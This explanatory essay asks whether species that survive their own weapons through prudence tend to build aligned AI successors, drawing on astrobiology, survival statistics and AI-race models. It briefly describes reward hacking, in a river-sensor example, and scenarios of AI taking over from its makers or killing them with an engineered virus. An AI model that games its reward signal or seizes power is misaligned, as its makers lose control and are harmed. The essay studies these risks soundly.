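# Whether cautious, long-surviving species are more likely to build aligned successors

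## What is being asked, and where does the idea come from?

Scientists who write about intelligent life beyond Earth have often supposed that very old civilizations are peaceful. They reason that a species able to signal between stars can also build weapons that could destroy it, so violent species should tend to die out early and the old ones should be those that learned restraint. Other writers expect the oldest civilizations to consist of machines. They argue that a species with enough time builds artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than itself, and power passes to the AI. A species' *successor* is the AI, or civilization of AIs, that it built and that takes over as the main power in a region. The *AI transition* is the period in which power passes to the successor or comes to depend on it.

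The two expectations are hard to reconcile, because the argument about weapons concerns the character of the creatures who survived, while anyone who met an old civilization would probably meet what those creatures had built. Whether peaceful species tend to have peaceful successors depends on whether they manage to pass on their values. One hopeful answer is that the caution that helped a species survive its own weapons would also help it do so.

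### The peaceful survivors

Carl Sagan, then an astronomer at Harvard, gave an early form of the argument in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963). He wanted to know how many advanced civilizations exist in the Galaxy now, and he used a formula that he credited mainly to the astronomer Frank Drake. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chances that a star goes on to have suitable planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by L, the average number of years for which a technical civilization stays able and willing to communicate. Sagan's guesses were ten new stars a year, one suitable planet per star, life on every such planet, intelligence on one in ten of those, and technology on one in ten of those again:

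N = 10 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.1 L

On these figures, a new technical civilization appears about every ten years, and the number that exist today depends only on how long each one lasts.

Sagan considered two extremes for L, the average lifetime of a communicating civilization. In one, a civilization destroys itself within a hundred years of becoming able to communicate. In the other, it "learns to live with itself" in that time, and Sagan thought it would then be unlikely ever to destroy itself and likely to last more than a hundred million years. The Galaxy would hold fewer than ten civilizations if all of them followed the first course and more than ten million if all followed the second. Sagan guessed that at least a few percent survive that first century, and settled on an average lifetime of ten million years and about a million civilizations.

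His numbers show why the survivors' character matters so much. Suppose three civilizations in a hundred last a hundred million years and the other 97 last a century. If one civilization arises every ten years, the Galaxy would at any moment contain about 300,000 long-lived civilizations and about ten short-lived ones. Survivors would make up nearly the whole population even though few civilizations survive. A *survival filter* is a danger that removes some civilizations, so that those left differ on average from those that faced it. The usual example is Sagan's perilous first century.

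Three years later Sagan and the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii published *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966). Sagan's additions were about as long as Shklovskii's original text. *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), by the historian of astronomy Steven Dick, lists the book among works that conclude extraterrestrials must be older and wiser than humans. By Dick's account, Shklovskii had by the end of his life become pessimistic about how long civilizations last, partly because of political events in the Soviet Union.

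Sagan kept returning to the idea, though his claims about it varied. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1979), he described humanity as passing through a "technological adolescence" of nuclear arsenals, national hatreds and damage to its own environment. Humans had only just acquired radio astronomy, so any society even slightly less advanced could not transmit, and a signal would almost certainly come from one far more advanced. Its sender would have survived the dangerous years, so a single message would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence". This argument concerns only survival. Sagan offered only suggestions about how mature civilizations behave, such as a galactic ethic of leaving younger societies alone, and he admitted that few of these possibilities could be assessed with any confidence.

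A passage that the quotation site Quotewise attributes to Sagan goes much further. Sagan calls it pointless to worry about the malevolence of an advanced civilization, because its long survival probably means that "they have learned to live with themselves and others". The words "and others" matter because a species could stop fighting within its own ranks and remain dangerous to everyone else. Sagan infers both kinds of peace from age alone. The final episode of his television series *Cosmos*, as transcribed in organism.earth's *Who Speaks for Earth?*, makes the narrower claim that the beings who endure have learned to live with their technology and themselves.

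Sagan's book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) comes closest to naming the trait this idea depends on. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *self-destruction*, some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come safely through their time of perils, while others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish. *Prudence* here means a species' disposition to hold back, test and plan when a technology could destroy it. A species also needs *institutional competence*, the ability to make rules for dangerous technology and get everyone to keep them. Sagan mentions luck alongside prudence and does not say how much each contributes to survival.

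Later writers disagree about how far to trust the peaceful picture. Korhonen, in *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), considers it at least as plausible as a Galaxy of hostile or hiding civilizations, and cites simulations in which cooperative civilizations tend to outcompete aggressive ones over the long run. Korhonen also argues that the threat of retaliation would probably deter even irrationally aggressive civilizations, but a civilization that is merely deterred has no peaceful values to pass on. Kent, in *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), would like to believe that advanced aliens are civilized, but sees little in the last few thousand years on Earth to support that belief. Everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for scarce resources and to reproduce, and Kent sees no guarantee that a species loses these tendencies before it can travel between stars, though he allows that enlightened self-interest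 may eventually prevail.

### The machine heirs

All of these arguments treat the old civilization as a living species, which Dick thinks is probably a mistake. He dates the Big Bang to 13.7 billion years ago and says Sun-like stars had formed within about a billion years of it. If intelligence then takes five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, it first appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. In our own Galaxy, intelligence could be four or five billion years old. Dick then argues that a technological civilization can last a very long time, and that over such a period culture, which changes much faster than genes, will have remade its members.

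Dick derives the direction of the change from what he calls the Intelligence Principle. Knowledge and intelligence give a society an advantage, so one that can increase its intelligence will do so, or fail to "at its own peril". Genetic engineering could take a species part of the way, but the structure of the brain limits it, and AI has no such limit. From this Dick draws a rough timetable. A technological civilization is biological for its first hundred years. Between a hundred and a thousand years it may be a mixture of organism and machine, and beyond a thousand it has almost certainly become a *postbiological civilization*, one whose dominant minds are artificial. If the biological stage lasts a thousand years and intelligence has had a billion years to develop, only one civilization in a million is still biological. The reasoning resembles Sagan's in that the kind of civilization that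 lasts longest makes up most of those in existence.

Dick explains long lifetimes differently from Sagan, whose surviving civilizations last because they learned to live with themselves. Dick doubts that a man-made catastrophe would end a civilization, and expects part of it to survive even a nuclear world war in good enough condition to carry on. His argument doesn't require the species that build successors to be gentle.

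The idea that machines might take over was already in print when Sagan and Shklovskii's book appeared. Dick recounts that in the same year MacGowan and Ordway argued that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to complete domination by them. The only way they saw to avoid this was to keep the machines much less intelligent than the society itself, and to destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals. Shklovskii and Sagan ended their book with a chapter on AI and galactic civilizations, but Dick judges it very general and easily lost among chapters that assumed biological beings. The book thus contained both the argument that survivors are wise and the argument that survivors are machines, but nobody connected the two.

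Dick expects such machines to go on seeking knowledge, and he regards how they use it as a question of values, as it is for humans. They would be capable of great good or evil over a far larger domain than any biological species commands. He mentions that their makers could program darker purposes into them, or that the machines could acquire such purposes through their own evolution.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more worried. As Futurism's *The Goals of Extraterrestrial AI May “Conflict With Those of Biological Life”* reports, she suggests that biological intelligence may have given way to synthetic intelligence many times across the cosmos, and that the resulting minds may be far more intelligent and durable than biological life and have goals that conflict with its own. They may also lack consciousness. Schneider argues that humans value other animals' consciousness because we are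 conscious ourselves, which is why we think killing a chimpanzee is worse than eating an apple. A mind without consciousness might place no special value on us. She also doesn't assume that makers will stay in control of what they make. She writes that able computer scientists are working on how to control AI that surpasses human intelligence, but many people fear that the problem is insurmountable.

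### Why a peaceful parent is not enough

*Alignment* is the task of getting an AI to pursue the values its makers would endorse. Suppose a town builds a system to keep its river clean, and trains it by rewarding good readings from a sensor downstream. The system is aligned with the town if it learns to purify the river, but misaligned if it learns to rinse the sensor with clean water while the river stays filthy, even though the readings are good. An *aligned successor* pursues the values its makers would endorse, whatever those values are, and a *misaligned successor* has goals that differ from them. Calling a successor aligned does not imply moral approval, since an aligned successor built by makers who prized conquest would pursue conquest.

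The *orthogonality thesis* claims that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. If so, we cannot count on a successor to be peaceful just because it is intelligent enough to see that peace is wise. A chess program, for example, looks ahead through possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same search looks just as effectively for ways to lose. The thesis implies that knowing how capable a mind is does not settle what it is trying to do, but it does not imply that most intelligent minds have terrible goals.

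In *Notes on Intelligence in the Universe* (1977), the computer scientist John McCarthy drew a related distinction between alien intelligence and alien motives. He expected alien intelligence to qualitatively resemble human intelligence, because similar problems call for similar methods. But he thought alien motives might be vastly different, since many features of human motives have nothing to do with surviving in a technological culture.

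Together these ideas reveal a gap in Sagan's argument. Any restraint that the survival filter selected for belongs to the parent species. If alignment fails, the successor's goals could be almost anything, however restrained its parent was. To a distant observer, a misaligned successor that replaced its makers a hundred million years ago might look like a long-surviving civilization, and by Sagan's reasoning its age would be evidence that it had learned to live with others.

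### The proposed repair

The gap might close if prudence did two jobs. A species accustomed to holding back could delay its most capable AI until it had tested the system thoroughly, and a species whose rules hold could stop its most reckless members from going first. In that case the prudence that averts self-destruction would also make alignment succeed, and peaceful parents would tend to have peaceful machine heirs. Written out in full, the inference has five links:

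1. Survival shows prudence. Species that have lived for a long time with technology able to destroy them are, on average, more prudent than the species that perished.
2. Prudence carries over to AI. A species that was careful with its weapons is also careful in its AI transition.
3. The carry-over is enough for alignment. The extra care makes the difference, in a fair share of cases, between an aligned successor and a misaligned one.
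4. The parent's values are peaceful, so that a successor which keeps them is peaceful too.
5. Such successors become common. They last, and they come to hold a large part of the inhabited universe.

The first three links are about tendencies, so they could hold even if most prudent species failed at alignment, as long as reckless species failed more often. The conclusion that old civilizations are mostly peaceful requires more than these tendencies, because it depends on how many aligned successors there are and what they value.

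Any of the five links can fail even if the other four hold. The survivors may have been lucky, or may never have faced the danger. Sagan himself thought it conceivable that some worlds set up planetary governments before weapons of mass destruction become available. A species could be careful with bombs and careless with software, if the two call for different habits. *Alignment difficulty*, the amount of skill, time and coordination a species needs to make its successor aligned, could be so great that even careful species fail, or so slight that careless ones succeed too. A species could also be patient and orderly but cruel, and an aligned successor would preserve its cruelty. And peaceful successors might be numerous but stay close to home, leaving most of the universe to *expansionist civilizations*, which spread as fast as they can and hold what they reach.

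## Does surviving dangerous technology show that a species is prudent?

The inference starts by moving from long survival to prudence, and danger could link the two through *selection* or *learning*. In selection, no species changes, but reckless ones destroy themselves more often, so the survivors tend to be more prudent. In learning, a species comes close to destroying itself, takes fright and becomes more careful. Similarly, a dangerous mountain road ends up with careful drivers because some careless ones go over the edge while others skid, stop short of the drop and drive more slowly from then on. Selection takes a long time and many extinctions, whereas learning can happen within a generation, but only if the species survives its mistakes.

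### How fast the reckless die out

Suppose that one species in five is prudent and has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year after it acquires nuclear weapons, while the rest have a 1% chance. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rates.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 species, 200 are prudent and 800 are reckless. A prudent species has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year, so its chance of surviving 80 years is 0.999^80, or 92%. A reckless species has a 99% chance of surviving each year, which gives it a 45% chance of surviving 80 years. After 80 years, about 185 prudent species and 358 reckless ones remain, so 34% of the survivors are prudent.

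The general rule is a form of Bayes's theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × (survival chance if prudent ÷ survival chance if reckless)

The prior odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The ratio of survival chances after 80 years is about 2.06, which gives posterior odds of about 0.52, and odds of 0.52 to 1 are the same thing as 34%. The ratio grows every year:

| Years with the weapons | Prudent species left | Reckless species left | Prudent share of survivors |
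|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 80 | 92% | 45% | 34% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | 60% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | over 99.9% |

In this example, prudent species become the majority of survivors only after about 150 years, though this happens sooner if the weapons are more dangerous to reckless species. If reckless species had a 5% risk of dying out each year, 93% of the survivors at 80 years would be prudent, compared with only 21% if the risk were 0.2%. Survival is therefore strong evidence of prudence only where a reckless species would probably have died out in the same time. Sagan's guess about the first century implies that far more species die out than in this example. The survivors could then be strongly selected for prudence, provided that prudence was why they survived.

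An outside observer could also mistake selection for learning. In the example, the average yearly risk among the living species starts at 0.82%, falls to 0.69% after 80 years and is close to 0.1% after a thousand, though no species has become any safer. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, discuss a general pattern of this sort, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. They note that many different mechanisms can produce this pattern. So even if old civilizations ended less often than young ones, that would not show that civilizations grow wiser.

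### AI may arrive before the filter has done much

Humans built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and about eighty years later several companies are trying to build AI more capable than humans. If that interval is typical, few reckless species destroy themselves before they reach the AI transition. In the example, nearly two in three species about to build a successor are still reckless. Almost no reckless species would remain after a thousand years, but the argument about weapons gives no reason to expect such a long interval.

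Survival also stops being a test of a species' prudence once power passes to an AI successor, because further survival then depends on the successor. Suppose that every species in the example builds AI in year 80 and that every successor, aligned or not, then lasts a hundred million years. The probability that the makers were prudent is still 34%, because only the first 80 years are evidence about their prudence. An observer who put the full age into the formula would wrongly be almost certain that they were prudent. The probability would be higher if prudent species were better at leaving durable successors, but assuming this would come close to assuming the conclusion.

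Great age is hard to explain without such a change. The prudent species in the example last a thousand years on average, and fewer than one in a hundred reach five thousand. A civilization a million years old must at some point have cut its yearly risk to almost nothing. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) sketched how this might happen by simulating ten million lifetimes. The risk of ending rises for the first thousand years, holds steady until ten thousand and then falls, as they would expect if organic life gave way to artificial life. The median lifetime was only about 800 years, yet more than 100,000 lifetimes exceeded a million years. Balbi and Ćirković offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. They add that most long-lived feats of engineering would probably need very stable societies. That counts in favour of Sagan's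 picture, though the stability could belong to the machines rather than the species that built them.

Astronomers are also much more likely to detect signs of technology, or *technosignatures*, that last a long time. In a separate simulation, Balbi and Ćirković generated a million technosignatures with durations spread evenly across the orders of magnitude up to a billion years. Among those detectable from Earth today, the median age was over a hundred million years. A technosignature can also outlive its makers, as a beacon in a stable orbit might, so an old one need not come from a long-lived civilization.

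Balbi and Grimaldi show that the first signal we detect could instead be a brief one. Long-lasting emissions need a great deal of energy, and they may be so rare that their longer visibility doesn't make up for it. If emissions become much rarer the longer they last, as in one version of this assumption, a detected signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years. A brief signal would be no evidence of long survival, and a very old one might come from a civilization that survived so long because of its AI. We would learn little from either about how prudent the makers were before they built AI.

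### Learning from near misses

Learning could raise the share of prudent species as much in decades as selection does in centuries. Suppose that, in the example, half of the reckless species still alive in year 20 have a bad scare and run only a 0.1% risk from then on. By year 80, about 185 of the survivors are prudent by nature, 308 are prudent by experience and 179 are still reckless, so the prudent share is 73% instead of 34%. If AI follows nuclear weapons within a century, the first link depends mainly on whether species learn.

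*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives reasons to expect that species mostly don't act prudently. In its scenario, the monster Cthulhu is asleep in the Pacific and will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity, unless everyone cooperates on a defence that humanity could realistically afford. The evidence is public and widely accepted. The essay still predicts that humanity will fail, because the defence costs money now and its benefits come much later. A leader who spends on it loses ground to one who spends on growth or arms, and a researcher who works on it publishes less than a rival who doesn't. Competition therefore keeps weakening the people who take the danger seriously.

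The author allows that competition can favour skill at survival, but only if disasters come often and most of those they strike survive. Organisms evolved immune systems because infections are frequent and usually not fatal, so those with better defences had an advantage. If disasters are too rare, anyone who prepares for them loses out to competitors who don't, and if they are too severe, nobody survives to benefit from having prepared. The author thinks the dangers that could end a civilization are mostly rare and catastrophic, and so fall outside the narrow range in which preparation gives an advantage. Even a species that had learned to handle familiar threats might not be able to handle a new one.

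Readers of *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* objected that survivable disasters are common among smaller groups. One wrote that people within a tribe compete, but tribes whose members put private gain above the group's survival die out, and that the same is true of species and probably of nations. A second reader thought there were too few societies for this kind of selection to have much effect. A third replied that the lesson need not be genetic, because ideas pass easily between societies and the living can study what happened to neighbours that vanished. The second reader agreed that individuals do this but saw little sign that societies put much effort into it, and thought they had largely ignored the warning of Easter Island.

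Tribes and nations can learn caution from neighbours that a dangerous technology destroyed. A species can't learn this way about technologies that can destroy a whole planet's civilization, which are the ones that matter for inferring prudence from survival. Any neighbours destroyed by such a technology lived around other stars, and the species doesn't know about them. It can learn about the danger only from its own close calls or by reasoning about disasters that have not happened yet.

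Donald Hobson, a commenter, thought the essay assumed too much competition and too little foresight. He argued that groups that prepare for pandemics suffer fewer of them, and that even one recurring danger like this is enough to select against extreme short-sightedness. He also cited the global moratorium on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a coordinated response to a large, slow problem. The author agreed that much of this could well be right, but replied that a few threats that give no useful warning are enough to cause extinction.

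The author, who is Ukrainian, gave the Russian invasion as another example. In this account, Ukraine had neglected its defences, and it reorganized itself around survival only because the first assault failed and the war dragged on, which the author calls a great stroke of luck. Another commenter hoped for something similar with AI, an accident bad enough to frighten everyone that happens before much more capable systems exist.

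None of these writers has data on civilizations, and the essay's author says the model could easily be wrong. But both sides agree that species learn from disasters they survive, so two species with the same survival record may differ greatly in what they have learned. One may have had several near misses, as humanity has had with nuclear weapons, while the other had none over the same period and learned nothing.

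### Luck, mild technology and stagnation

Prudence is only one of the things that can keep a species alive. The physician John Sotos separated it from another in a simple model of how long civilizations last. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), Sotos used two quantities. E is the number of people, groups or governments that hold the means to end their civilization. P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, whether from malice, madness or a faulty safety catch. If the holders act independently, the chance that the civilization survives for y years is

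C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median lifetime is roughly 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. For nuclear weapons Sotos puts E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median lifetime of a thousand years would then require each leader to run a yearly risk of no more than 0.035%.

Biotechnology worries Sotos more, because it could put the same power into many more hands. To estimate roughly how many, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed and found about 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers involving genetic techniques in eight years. If 10,000 people could end civilization and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any year, the risk would reach 1% within ten years. If a million people each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year, the median lifetime of a civilization would be about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one civilization in 10^24 would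 be left, a number roughly equal to Sotos's figure for the stars in the visible universe.

In this model, survival depends only on E, the number of holders, multiplied by P, the yearly chance that each one uses the weapon. A species might therefore survive equally well with a mild technology or with prudent holders. Two holders who each run a 0.035% yearly risk are as dangerous as 10,000 holders who are each 5,000 times less likely to act. The species with two holders may be safe only because its weapon happens to be hard to build, while the one with 10,000 would need extraordinary restraint. E isn't purely a matter of luck, since a species with good institutions might keep a weapon in few hands or build defences against it, which Sotos counts as lowering E. But an observer who knew only that the species had survived could not tell which of these explanations was right.

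Sotos gives every civilization in a calculation the same E and the same P, so the one in 10^24 that survives was no more careful than the others. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) similarly suggests that the ordinary statistics of survival in a dangerous universe, rather than a single great barrier, may explain why advanced life seems rare. Selection can raise the share of prudent species only if species differ in prudence to begin with. Where they do differ, luck explains short survival much better than long survival. All 358 reckless survivors in year 80 of the earlier example were lucky, but by year 1,000 we should expect none of them to be left.

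A species can also survive without being tested, by never developing the dangerous technology or by giving it up. *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) mentions that a long-lived civilization might abandon spaceflight and so become undetectable. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* points out, however, that a species that halts its technology still has to face asteroids and a brightening sun.

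A species may also neither progress steadily nor stagnate, but lose and regain its technology repeatedly. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes such civilizations by their *duty cycle*, the fraction of their lifespan in which they are technologically active. A species is exposed to its own weapons only during its active years. If the species in the earlier example had a duty cycle of 10%, a thousand-year history would contain a hundred years of danger, and the prudent share of survivors would be 38% instead of over 99.9%. However, some members would survive each collapse, so such a species might have more chances to learn from disaster than one that never collapsed.

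### Why every species finds that it survived

Civilization has survived eighty years with nuclear weapons, but if it hadn't, nobody would be here to look back on them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) studies how this affects estimates of risk. An anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that we can't observe because events there would have prevented us from existing.

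Their simplest example is a supervolcanic eruption. Let P now be the chance that one occurs in a given period, and Q the chance that humans survive it. Survivors who look back will find an eruption in their past with probability

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption (P) is 50% and the chance of surviving one (Q) is 10%, then out of a hundred planets, fifty have no eruption and fifty have one, and people survive on five of those. Of the 55 planets that still have people, only five, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 5.5 times higher. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give us no confidence about the frequency of events that would certainly have killed us. They were concerned mainly with natural hazards, and remark that the distant past is usually little guide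 to man-made ones. But the same reasoning seems to apply to nuclear war, since any species that checks, prudent or reckless, will find that it has survived so far.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the conclusion. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas imagines Martians who face no danger and have watched the Earth for many generations. If they have seen no fatal eruption, they should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling who studies the geological record has the same information about volcanoes. The only difference is that the Earthling knows "I live on Earth" and the Martian knows "I live on Mars", and neither fact bears on how often volcanoes erupt, so the Earthling should reach the same conclusion.

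Thomas also explains that the factor of 5.5 leaves out the fact that survival is evidence of a low eruption rate. On planets that still have people, the record tends to show fewer eruptions than the true rate would predict, but the true rate is also likely to be lower on those planets. With a long enough record, these two effects cancel, and the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate.

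Thomas's argument seems stronger, because our conclusions should depend on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have existed to observe different evidence. But the dispute makes little difference to a species judging its own prudence after eighty years. On the illustrative numbers, its chance of being prudent stays at 20% if its own survival is given no weight as evidence and rises to 34% if survival is given full weight.

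Survivors can mislead outside observers too. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because anyone who looks for centenarians will find people who did not die young. An astronomer who finds one very old civilization learns equally little about how dangerous its early years were, and without knowing that, the astronomer can't judge how much prudence it took to survive them.

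### When AI is itself the danger

Some writers suggest that AI could itself be the *Great Filter*, a barrier that stops almost all life from becoming advanced and widespread, rather than something a species builds after passing it. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) argues that AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on computation and data, while settling other planets is slow because it is limited by energy, materials and biology. A species would therefore tend to build superintelligent AI while all its members still live on one planet, where a single disaster can kill them all.

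Garrett describes two such disasters. Rival groups might build AI into their weapons before it is superintelligent, and its speed could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Or a superintelligent AI might see its makers as a nuisance and eliminate them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Based on these risks, Garrett estimates that technical civilizations last about 100 to 200 years. On optimistic assumptions about how often they arise, the number in the Galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, or one or two. That would explain why searches for other civilizations have found nothing.

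We can estimate an upper limit on how long technological civilizations last from the fact that we haven't detected any others, even without a theory of what ends them. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) assumes that the Galaxy has about a million habitable Earth-like planets, each of which stays habitable for about five billion years and produces one technological civilization in that time. The expected number alive at any moment is then the average lifetime divided by 5,000 years. If we are the only one, the average lifetime can be at most about 5,000 years.

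Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper limit, not a prediction, and that civilizations could last longer if fewer planets produce them. Even on their optimistic assumptions, the silence would be compatible with civilizations lasting up to about 100,000 years, since they could coexist but die out before finding each other. But if the lower figure is right, the Galaxy contains almost none of the ancient, wise civilizations Sagan hoped for.

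A well-known objection to Garrett's account is that an AI that kills its makers would survive them and could colonize space. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* accepts this and concludes that superintelligence can't be the Great Filter, because some superintelligence would already have conquered the universe around us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises a similar difficulty, which is that a civilization with advanced AI and industry that runs itself has no obvious reason not to send out at least a few quiet probes. Garrett agrees that a postbiological civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy, and takes the lack of any sign of one as evidence that civilizations rarely or never get that far.

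AI that destroys its makers can explain why we see no alien civilizations only if the AI perishes too or stays out of sight. In Garrett's war scenario it could perish, since a nuclear war could destroy the machines before they were able to maintain themselves. A superintelligence that deliberately wipes out its makers would outlive them, so it fits the explanation only if it later dies out, stays at home or hides.

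If careless use of AI usually destroys both the species and its machines, a civilization that has lasted long after building AI probably either took care with AI or was lucky. Its survival would be much better evidence of such care than surviving nuclear weapons would be. But if misaligned successors usually survive, careless species leave old civilizations behind just as careful ones do, and we can't use a civilization's age to tell which kind of species it came from. Garrett also points out that a species could reduce the danger by settling several planets before it builds superintelligent AI, so that an accident on one would not kill everyone. A reckless species with the necessary spaceflight technology could do this just as well as a prudent one.

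## Would the traits that avert nuclear war also help with AI?

Even if species that survive for a long time with nuclear weapons are more careful than those that perish, their care might not help with AI. Caspar Oesterheld gives a direct argument that it would in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*. Oesterheld wanted to know which values hold the most power across all existing civilizations, and approached this by asking what destroys civilizations and which ones survive.

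### Different dangers favour different species

Obstacles early in the history of life, such as the difficulty of forming a first cell, make civilizations rare without favouring any particular values. Later dangers select against values that often lead to extinction, collapse or stagnation.

If the main danger is war with weapons of mass destruction, peaceful civilizations survive more often. Oesterheld lists traits that might go with peacefulness, including democracy, capitalism, tolerance of differing values, a world government, global authoritarianism, and both using and not using such weapons as a deterrent. Because some of these traits are opposites, we can infer little about how a species avoided nuclear war from the fact that it did, and some of the traits would help with AI more than others.

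Other dangers threaten everyone at once and require large-scale cooperation. Oesterheld's examples include global warming, the exhaustion of resources and experiments that go catastrophically wrong, such as a particle collider that creates a black hole. Species that coordinate well are more likely to survive these, as are species that advance carefully rather than failing to contain their scientific curiosity or economic growth. Asteroids and supernovae threaten all species about equally. A species with a colony on another planet would be somewhat safer, but Oesterheld considers the difference negligible.

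Some catastrophes leave a civilization alive but change its values. The civilizations that later hold power can include both those that avoided such a catastrophe and those that came out of one with new values. So a survivor's peacefulness might be the result of a terrible war, not the reason it survived.

A civilization that loses control of its AI loses most of its power, even if the AI survives and spreads. Oesterheld argues that this danger selects for the same traits as the other dangers do. It favours careful, well-coordinated civilizations, as other risks from research do. It also favours peaceful ones, as nuclear war does, because an arms race would make AI especially hard to control.

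Oesterheld adds that a society with many *whole brain emulations* might be better at controlling AI. An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as its owner would. One possible reason is that emulations could think as fast as the AI they supervise. They would also carry over their owners' values without anyone having to specify them. If emulations do help, societies that have many of them would have more influence than those that go straight to AI of an entirely new design. But whether brain scanning matures before AI may depend more on which technology is easier than on how prudent the species is.

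Oesterheld calls all these claims speculative and does not expect them to have strong practical implications without further work. The claims show that the same traits could help against both dangers. How much they would help depends on what a prudent species would do differently.

### What caution could change

Most obviously, a cautious species might race less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

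A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

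s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, they choose total safety. The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1, so the gap between the most and least capable possible teams matters as much as the gap between total safety and none.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | Risk if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
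| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In one model of an AI race, two moderately hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities take every precaution, while five bitterly hostile teams cause a disaster four times in five. Armstrong and colleagues write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs", and they suggest building trust between nations, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. A peaceful species would start with less enmity, and a species with strong institutions could reduce the number of teams.

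Knowledge raises the risk in every row, because a team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which teams may also discover that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. In that model, knowing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if a small lead almost guarantees victory, and safer otherwise.

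Armstrong and colleagues assume a team that takes every precaution never causes a disaster. This leaves out the possibility that nobody knows which precautions work. Their model supports the idea that peaceful species give up less of the safety they could achieve, but it can't be used to estimate how much they could achieve.

A species that races less has more time for research, and some useful ideas take a long time to find even when they are simple. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, last updated in 2025, gives an example from neural networks. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated function that worked badly in networks with many layers. A much better replacement, the ReLU, simply turns negative numbers into zero. Yudkowsky thinks alignment may be similar. He says we could probably build an aligned superintelligence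 in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contained all the simple ideas that work. A patient species might be able to find those ideas before it builds a superintelligence.

But a species that postpones AI remains at risk from its other weapons while it waits. At the yearly risks used earlier (0.1% and 1%), those weapons would destroy about 10% of prudent species and 63% of reckless ones during a hundred-year delay. If both kinds would have a 40% chance of alignment by building AI now, waiting helps the prudent species only if it raises that chance above about 44%. Waiting hurts the reckless species even if it makes alignment certain, because only 37% of such species would survive the delay. So a species that is safe from its weapons can be patient with AI, while one that isn't may be right to hurry. A species whose weapons happen to be weak would have the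 same advantage without being prudent.

A prudent species might also be careful about what it publishes. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 question-and-answer session with invited participants, Yudkowsky observed that AI researchers earn status and salaries by publishing. Each step from a private result to a public paper, then to released code and finally to a released model, shortens the time left before someone builds dangerous AI. He wanted companies to let researchers keep discoveries to themselves without losing promotions. A species that had learned to guard its weapon designs might already have laws and habits for keeping such discoveries secret. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy can also make it harder for rival teams to build the trust they need to agree on anything.

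A prudent species might also act on warnings before it has seen any damage. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky describes what he thinks a surviving world looks like. It started work on its gravest problems earlier than we did, and half of its would-be string theorists went into alignment instead. When someone there suggests a danger that could kill everyone, others respond with a plan or a reason to expect that it won't happen, without waiting for experiments to settle the matter.

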